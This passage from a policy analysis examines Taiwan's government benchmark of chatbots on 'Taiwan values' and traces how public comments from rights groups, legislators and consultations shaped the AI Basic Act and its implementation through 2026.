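The ministry would presumably answer the charge that Taiwan has no single set of values by saying that the test uses only subjects on which people agree. This is a fair defence of each question, since few people in Taiwan would object to a chatbot saying that Beijing has never governed them.

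The test's score is limited in what it can mean because the test leaves out questions that divide Taiwan, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and those on which Taiwan and China agree, such as respect for parents. A chatbot that bullied users about the death penalty could still get full marks. The label "Taiwan values" is therefore too broad, and "differences from Beijing's account" would be more accurate.

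The label matters because the ministry wants buyers to use the results, and says that public results can help a company in government procurement. A ministry that buys a model for a school should know whether the model repeats Chinese propaganda. But a model that scores 98 per cent will not necessarily suit a Hakka village or an Indigenous school better than one that scores 88. The ranking's three measures don't cover Tang's plan to work with all the national languages either.

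Independent researchers have mostly tested for other things. In 2023 a team at MediaTek Research, part of a Taiwanese chip company, argued in *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* that the few existing tests were not broad enough, and proposed a new set. In a master's thesis, *Assessing Social Bias in Large Language Models through a Taiwanese Cultural Lens*, Hsieh studied prejudice rather than political viewpoint. LOPE, a linguistics laboratory at National Taiwan University, is developing questions about local culture, history and society for its *Taiwanese Cultural Benchmark*, but the project's page does not link to any publications yet.

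Tests of cultural knowledge and prejudice don't require a model to take a side, but they don't establish what it should do when people in Taiwan disagree. For such questions, a benchmark could drop the single answer and mark a model on whether it describes the main positions in a way that their supporters accept. The digital ministry has already used Polis and deliberative polling, which are both suited to this. If the "consensus" behind the values questions came from either one, outsiders could check its source.

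### What happened to the assembly's test

The centre has had more than two years to add the information-integrity criteria that the assembly supported. The March 2024 guideline has no information-integrity criterion among its ten aspects. When officials described the centre's plans to the British consultants in May 2024, they mentioned new evaluations for images, sound and multimodal models. The ranking's three measures and the laboratory's five aspects, as officials and ITRI described them in 2026, don't include information integrity either.

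The testers almost certainly knew about the proposal. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, ITRI worked with it on the assembly. The officials presented the centre and the assembly to the consultants in the same set of slides, but did not mention the proposed test.

The centre arguably covers the subject under accuracy, especially if its private questions now test for invented facts. But Tang had announced an interest in confabulation before the assembly met, so those questions could not be credited to the participants. The participants also cared about whether people can trace information to its source. The published descriptions include no test of this, such as asking a model where a claim about a medicine comes from, then checking whether the source exists and supports the claim.

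The ministry responded to the assembly in a different way in April 2024, when Tang asked AI companies for models to test. Tang told them that developers would benefit by learning whether each new version had got better or worse. Tang added that the centre could test any model with openly published weights (the numbers that make it work) without asking.

The centre has since tested models from OpenAI and Google, and the report on the September 2026 event lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as participants. This does not show that the companies did what they discussed with Tang, because GPT-5 was on sale before the AIEC published its first scores, and anyone can pay to send it questions. An AIEC report dated before a model's release would show that a company had agreed to the early testing Tang asked for.

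## Did public consultation change the AI Basic Act?

Public comments may have changed a few clauses of the AI Basic Act, but no published account of its drafting links a specific clause to a comment. In 2024 a group of legal reformers asked for a named authority, a deadline for updating other laws and a narrower exemption for research. The December 2025 Act includes all three, but legislators had also asked for some of them, and their influence is much easier to trace.

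### Where the draft came from

In Taiwan, a basic act sets principles and gives the government tasks, leaving the detailed rules to other laws. Chang Chung-hsin (2026), a law lecturer who used to work at the intellectual property office, traces the AI Basic Act's history in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*. Legislator Jason Hsu and 20 colleagues introduced the first AI bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party introduced another in September 2022, but neither made much progress. A hearing in December 2022 covered AI along with virtual currency, the metaverse and lessons for students on avoiding fraud.

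The cabinet then worked on its own bill. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* dates the start of planning to 2024, when the NSTC consulted industry, government and academia and held expert meetings. Yet in May 2023 the ministry had said the cabinet was already drafting the Act. If planning did begin in 2024, the results from Taipei and Tainan were available before drafting started, and the drafters could have used them.

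There is no sign that the assemblies changed the Act. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives a foreign source for each of the draft's seven principles. For example, it cites an OECD recommendation for human autonomy and a framework from Singapore for accountability. The transparency principle calls for suitable disclosure and labelling of AI output, which participants in both 2023 and March 2024 had strongly supported. But K&L Gates traces that principle to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, so the match isn't evidence that anyone consulted the assemblies' results.

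The public probably had little to add to the principles. Wang Chi-hsuan, a legal scholar, compared the NSTC's draft with one written by a private foundation and found that the principles in both differed little from those of other major countries. People could still influence who would apply the principles, by when, and what would happen to anyone who ignored them.

### Sixty days for comments

The NSTC published its draft on 15 July 2024 and took comments for 60 days, until 13 September. Ministries collect comments on draft laws through the Join platform, but organisations can also write to the agency directly. Access Now, an international digital rights group, e-mailed its comments to an NSTC official on the last day.

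The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese group that campaigns for better courts and laws, made the most detailed criticism. It supported having a law but compared this one to a train that could only accelerate. It objected mainly that the draft gave people no rights. Taiwan's basic law on education recognises rights that students and teachers can assert, and its basic law on Indigenous peoples recognises land rights. The foundation wanted similar rights for people affected by AI, such as a right to anonymity and a right to a genuine alternative.

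It also had several more technical complaints:

- The draft named no competent authority, the body responsible for a law.
- It set no deadline for bringing other laws into line, although the basic acts on communications and the oceans each allow two years.
- It said that the regulators of each industry "may" set risk standards, so they could also do nothing.
- It did not list any banned uses, as the European Union's AI Act does.
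- It exempted research and development from rules on responsibility without defining either, so a company could avoid those rules by claiming that its product was still in testing.

Access Now was more positive in its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024). It welcomed the government's decision to consult and supported the seven principles. But it wanted "risk" to mean mainly risk to human rights, and it called for a ban on any system whose developer could not sufficiently reduce its risks. It also asked for a public register of AI systems, covering at least those used by public authorities, and for more consultations as the text developed.

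The Taiwan Association for Human Rights was blunter in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*. It objected to a clause that would require officials to interpret other laws in ways that don't hinder new technology.

All three were rights groups, so their comments don't show what most commenters wanted. The NSTC had consulted companies before it released the draft. Groups that weren't part of that consultation probably had their first good chance to comment on a text during the 60 days.

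The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October, 39 days after comments closed. The digital ministry's account of the process mentions the experts, ministries and legislators whom officials consulted, but not the public's comments. Chang's history leaves them out too. A list of the comments, with the NSTC's reason for accepting or rejecting each, would show whether anyone had considered them seriously.

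### What vTaiwan and other groups added

vTaiwan's volunteers had listed the Act as a topic for 2024. Their contribution is hard to assess, because the available notes say very little about it. On 31 March 2025 the National Human Rights Commission, part of the Control Yuan, invited non-governmental groups to discuss AI and human rights. g0v's *3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*, the volunteers' shared notes, shows that vTaiwan planned to speak from the report of a meeting it had held on 20 December 2024. The commission's questions asked what each group had done to influence the bill. The notes give vTaiwan's answer in one line: it had held a discussion using a method called "read the room". They don't say what the participants wanted.

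The December meeting also took place almost two months after the NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet. Any views expressed there could still have reached the cabinet or the legislature, but came too late for the public comment period.

The other groups at the session did not all want the same thing. The Judicial Reform Foundation repeated that the law should start from people's rights, not from technological development. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights wanted the government to take stock of its own AI projects, because agencies often announce them only when the work is well advanced. But the Open Culture Foundation, which supports open-source software and open data, preferred principles developed from the bottom up and warned that legislating first often does harm. Amnesty International had already visited a minister to discuss human rights standards, bans, exemptions and risk assessment.

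Amnesty's visit may have been more useful than a comment on Join, because the minister could ask questions and Amnesty could reply. But such meetings are open only to groups that can get an appointment, and other people can't easily find out what was said.

Rights groups also tried to widen the debate. In a joint statement from early 2025, they put nine demands to President Lai Ching-te. The first was for digital rights legislation, which they had already drafted. Their draft included a right to ask for a decision not made by a machine.

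### Three versions of the law

The table compares the NSTC's draft, the cabinet's bill of 28 August 2025 and the Act. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) calls the cabinet's bill a slightly revised version of the draft. The middle column lists only the differences that K&L Gates or Chang reports.

| Subject | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Cabinet bill, August 2025 | Act, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
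| Principles | Seven | No change reported | Seven |
| Harmful uses | Government should prevent them; no list of bans | Digital ministry must write rules to restrict or ban them; national security added | Government must restrict or ban them under existing laws; no list of bans |
| Risk classification | Digital ministry promotes a framework; industry regulators may set standards | No change reported | Industry regulators must set risk-based rules |
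| Liability | Government sets rules on responsibility, compensation or insurance; all work before application is exempt | Rules cover high-risk uses; real-world testing and finished products are not exempt | As in the cabinet bill |
| Labour | Prepare for changes in the labour market | No change reported | Protect labour rights, narrow skill gaps and help people who lose jobs to AI find work |
| Children | Nothing reported | No change reported | Children's best interests come first; high-risk products must carry warnings |
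| Public participation | Cooperation between government and the private sector | No change reported | Consultation on evaluation tools; civil groups on a strategy committee |
| Competent authority | None | None, but the digital ministry coordinates | NSTC |
| Updating other laws | No deadline | No change reported | Within two years |

All three versions bind the government and not companies, so a company that ignores the seven principles breaks no rule in the Act itself. Chang therefore calls the Act "soft law", like the approaches of Japan and Singapore, whereas the European Union and South Korea have laws with penalties.

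### Which changes had commenters asked for?

The narrower exemption for research is the change most likely to have been caused by comments. The July 2024 draft exempted everything that happened before a system's application. The Judicial Reform Foundation pointed out the loophole, and Amnesty raised exemptions with a minister. The cabinet's next version closed much of it by denying the exemption to companies that test a system in real conditions or sell a product based on their research. For example, if a hospital tried out a diagnostic program on patients, the developer could have argued under the first draft that the program was still in development, but that argument fails under the Act.

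The timing and content are both consistent with the foundation's comments having influenced the drafters, but the drafters could have found the solution in the European Union's AI Act without reading those comments. That act also excludes real-world testing from its research exemption, and Taiwan's drafters were already borrowing from European texts. A drafting note from between September 2024 and August 2025 that cited the comments would settle the question.

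Two other changes closely match the foundation's requests. Industry regulators must now set risk-based rules ("shall" replaced the draft's "may"), and the government has two years to update other laws. The two-year deadline is weaker evidence of the foundation's influence than it seems, because two of the three basic acts whose deadlines the foundation had cited also allow two years (the third allows three). Anyone who used those two acts as models would have chosen the same deadline.

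The foundation had less success with its larger demands. The Act ended up with better procedure, but it gives individuals no new rights that they can assert in court and lists no banned uses. It still defines only one term, "artificial intelligence", although the foundation had pointed out that the European law defines 68. Access Now didn't get its public register or its definition of risk. Chang, whose main interest is copyright, also thinks the Act's greatest defect is its failure to set out people's rights, rather than its lack of penalties.

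The clauses on children and labour are harder to trace. ECPAT Taiwan, a child protection group, told the Human Rights Commission that developers should design products to be safe for children from the start, but the notes don't record a request for the clause on children. The 2024 draft already covered labour. The Act now requires the government to help people who lose their jobs to AI find work. It doesn't address whether workers or employers would benefit from the time AI saves, which participants in Taipei had asked in 2023.

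One clause became stronger even though a commenter, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, disliked it. When laws conflict, Article 11 now gives priority to promoting new technologies and services, provided that this respects the seven principles. Chang traces the article to bills by the legislators Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen, which gave identical explanations for it.

Chang doubts that the article can work as written. It also directs the government to "provide" fair use of material for training AI, although copyright law and the courts determine what counts as fair use. And in Taiwan a specific law normally overrides a general one, so a basic act can't simply override copyright law. Chang gives the example of the national library, which by law must let visitors read every thesis, even when its author objects. Chang prefers to believe that the seven principles bar the library from giving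 those theses to a developer to train a language model, but someone could argue that the article allows it.

### Why the NSTC ended up in charge

On 26 February 2025 the cabinet transferred the bill from the NSTC to the digital ministry. According to Chang, it did so because AI affects national security and people's rights, and because the ministry already handled risk management and data governance. K&L Gates reports that the ministry was to coordinate the work of other agencies. The transfer did not give it the larger role of competent authority, and the cabinet's bill, like most basic acts, did not name one.

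Legislators insisted on naming an authority, and chose the NSTC. Chang traces this change to six bills, whose lead sponsors all belonged to the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party. The Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party together had enough votes to pass a law the cabinet didn't like.

The legislature began public hearings and review meetings in April 2025, four months before the cabinet's bill arrived. Chuang, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025*, had counted three or four competing versions in the legislature when the cabinet still hoped to submit its own by the end of 2024. The Legislative Yuan's *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025) records a joint meeting of its education and transport committees on 14 May, at which Ko spoke for just under five minutes.

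The cabinet told that meeting in writing that it had reservations about another of the legislators' ideas, a national AI strategy committee, because existing arrangements between ministries could, it argued, deal with any emergency. The legislators put the committee into the Act anyway, made the premier its convener and gave its secretarial work to the NSTC. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reported that by December the NSTC was the governing authority for AI. The digital ministry kept the risk framework and the evaluation tools.

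Chang doesn't explain why legislators preferred the NSTC to the digital ministry, but the episode shows how much more influence they had than commenters. The Judicial Reform Foundation had told the government in 2024 that the law needed a competent authority, and a year later the cabinet's bill still had none. The cabinet gave way only to legislators, who could outvote it. The digital ministry reports that it "took the initiative to visit" legislators to discuss their proposals, but it doesn't mention visiting anyone who had commented.

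Legislators could also have taken up the commenters' requests. A member who had read the foundation's submission might well have put a named authority into a bill, and that would count as influence even if the NSTC had never read the submission. Any evidence of this would probably be in the explanatory notes to the six bills.

Legislators' proposals were not always adopted either. Wan Mei-ling's bill would have made protecting intellectual property one of the Act's principles, and Ko supported the idea in an amendment. The legislature dropped it, and Chang thinks this was probably because members feared that it would slow AI down. Similar wording can also give a false impression of who influenced the Act. Chang credits the Taiwan People's Party with the incentives for industry in Article 10, but the NSTC's draft of July 2024 already included subsidies and tax breaks.

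### What the Act requires on participation

The Act has two specific provisions for involving people outside government. Article 5 requires the digital ministry and other agencies to offer or recommend tools for evaluating high-risk AI, and to consult interest groups, industry, academics, civil society groups and legal experts on the development of those tools. Article 6 requires the strategy committee to include academics, companies and civil groups that work on AI, alongside ministers and the heads of local governments. The committee meets at least once a year and sets national guidelines for AI.

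The duty to consult could affect the AI Evaluation Center. According to Chang, the digital ministry set up the centre partly to help regulators decide which uses are high-risk. If the ministry offers the centre's tests for that purpose, it will have to consult outsiders about them, whereas the centre's 2024 guideline gave the public no part in choosing the questions. Legal experts and civil groups could then ask who decides what counts as a "Taiwan value".

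Neither provision gives ordinary citizens a role. The people consulted under Article 5 are experts or speak for organisations, and the premier convenes the committee. The Act doesn't require the government to reply to what it hears, to publish it, or to hold anything like the March 2024 assembly. Binding regulations will still go through a comment period, as they would have without the Act, under Taiwan's general law on administrative procedure. Article 10 may give outsiders their most useful new right, though an indirect one, by requiring an annual public report on what the government's AI programmes have achieved.

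### What has followed since January 2026

The Act took effect on 14 January 2026. The legislature had also passed resolutions with shorter deadlines than the Act's own. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists four tasks, with the time allowed for each after the Act came into force:

- three months to publish assessments of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender equality;
- six months to assess the risks of the AI that government agencies already use;
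- 12 months to set rules or internal controls for the government's use of AI;
- 24 months to bring other laws into line.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs counted the three months for its human rights assessment from the vote in December, which made the schedule even tighter. Officials agreed on a plan on 23 January and sent the finished report to the cabinet on 13 March. In between, they consulted about 30 experts, collected 38 questionnaires from experts and agencies, and held one meeting with academics, lawyers and civil groups.

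The questionnaire described 18 possible harms. Respondents rated each from 1 to 5 on how likely it was and how much damage it would do, and the ministry multiplied the two ratings to give a score of up to 25. Cyberattacks made easier by AI came first with 19.1, followed by illegal or harmful content with 19.0 and deepfakes with 18.6. Decisions by governments or companies without human review or a way to appeal came sixth, with 17.2.

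AI concentrating jobs and pay in fewer hands came 16th, with 14.3. In the ministry's report on the Taipei workshop, the question of who gains from AI had come first. The two exercises asked different questions, since the experts were scoring harm to human rights, and both groups were small. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that experts will raise the same problems as other people. (They agreed on some things: false information and over-reliance on AI worried both groups.)

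The ministry acknowledged this weakness, writing that it did not have time to fully include the first-hand views of the groups most directly affected by AI, and that its experts had limited knowledge of disadvantaged groups. It also described the experts' suggestions as material for further study rather than commitments. If the government sets up the permanent system of assessments that the legislature asked it to consider, it could recruit disabled people or gig workers directly.

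The risk framework was not ready either. Baker McKenzie reported that the ministry was aiming for the first quarter of 2026, but in its March assessment the ministry was still working on a draft. Regulators in finance, health and other fields need the framework before they can write their own rules, so a delay uses up part of the two years they have.

Guidance for officials came sooner. Taiwan AI Wise Agent Network's *AI Law*, a page run by researchers at Academia Sinica, lists a March 2026 handbook on AI in the public sector. The ministry based it on foreign guidelines and offers it for reference, so agencies do not have to follow it.

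The public could learn the most from the six-month task, which requires agencies to assess the risks of the AI they already use. To do that, agencies first have to list it, which is close to what the Taiwan Association for Human Rights and Access Now had asked for. By Baker McKenzie's count, the deadline fell in July 2026. But Baker McKenzie says agencies must complete the assessments, not that they must publish them. If the government published the list, it would have most of a public register without having to change the law.

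The Ministry of Digital Affairs sought public comments on a related bill that it was in charge of, the *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization*, which was meant to open up more data for AI. The Control Yuan had found that the TAIDE team could gather only 58 data sets from the public sector, of which just two were available in full on the government's open data platform. The ministry announced the bill on 15 July 2025 and took comments until 15 August, about half the time that the NSTC had allowed for the AI Basic Act.

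A month is a short time for a bill with such wide effects. Chang noticed that the bill defined government data to include anything an agency had "obtained", which could cover books and photographs whose copyright belongs to someone else. A publisher would want to know about that clause but could easily hear of the bill only after the deadline.

The ministry's plans give little sign of a wider role for the public. Its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* page lists the risk framework, the evaluation tools and data sharing as the three main tasks for the future, but not public consultation about them.

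### Would a sampled assembly have done better?

The digital ministry credits "the joint efforts of all parties" with making the Act more comprehensive, which is true in the sense that the Act covers more than the draft did. Critics were still unhappy when the bill entered cross-party talks in late 2025. In *Is Anyone There?*, the Judicial Reform Foundation complained that it was hard to find people in the bill. It feared that misuse of AI could make existing injustices self-reinforcing.

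An open consultation is useful for catching problems like the one the foundation raised in its comments, where the word "may" would have let regulators do nothing. A random sample of citizens, given an afternoon and a handbook, would almost certainly have missed it. Open comment is also inexpensive to run, and anyone can take part without an invitation.

But the NSTC could not learn from such comments how many people in Taiwan agreed with them. It could treat the foundation's call for enforceable rights as the view of one pressure group, and the consultation would have given it no evidence to the contrary. A sampled assembly like the one in March 2024 might have provided that evidence. That sample had too many graduates and office workers, but the NSTC would have found it difficult to dismiss a majority of 80 or 90 per cent in it as a minority interest.

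The ministry never asked a sample like that about the Act. The March 2024 assembly dealt with online platforms and false information, and took place four months before the NSTC published its draft. Nobody asked its participants whether people should have a right to refuse an automated decision, or whether new technology should take priority when laws conflict. Deliberation seems most useful for questions like these, because they involve choosing between things people value and require no drafting skill. Many participants changed their minds about algorithm disclosure during the discussion, so it would be unwise to guess how they would have answered.

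The cabinet and legislature could also have ignored the results of a sampled assembly. But those results could have given legislators a reason to vote for the rights that commenters wanted, as Tang hoped the March 2024 assembly would help to pass the Anti-Fraud Act. For its national guidelines, the strategy committee could put two or three of the hardest choices to a random sample before it settles the text, and then post the draft on Join for people who read clauses closely.
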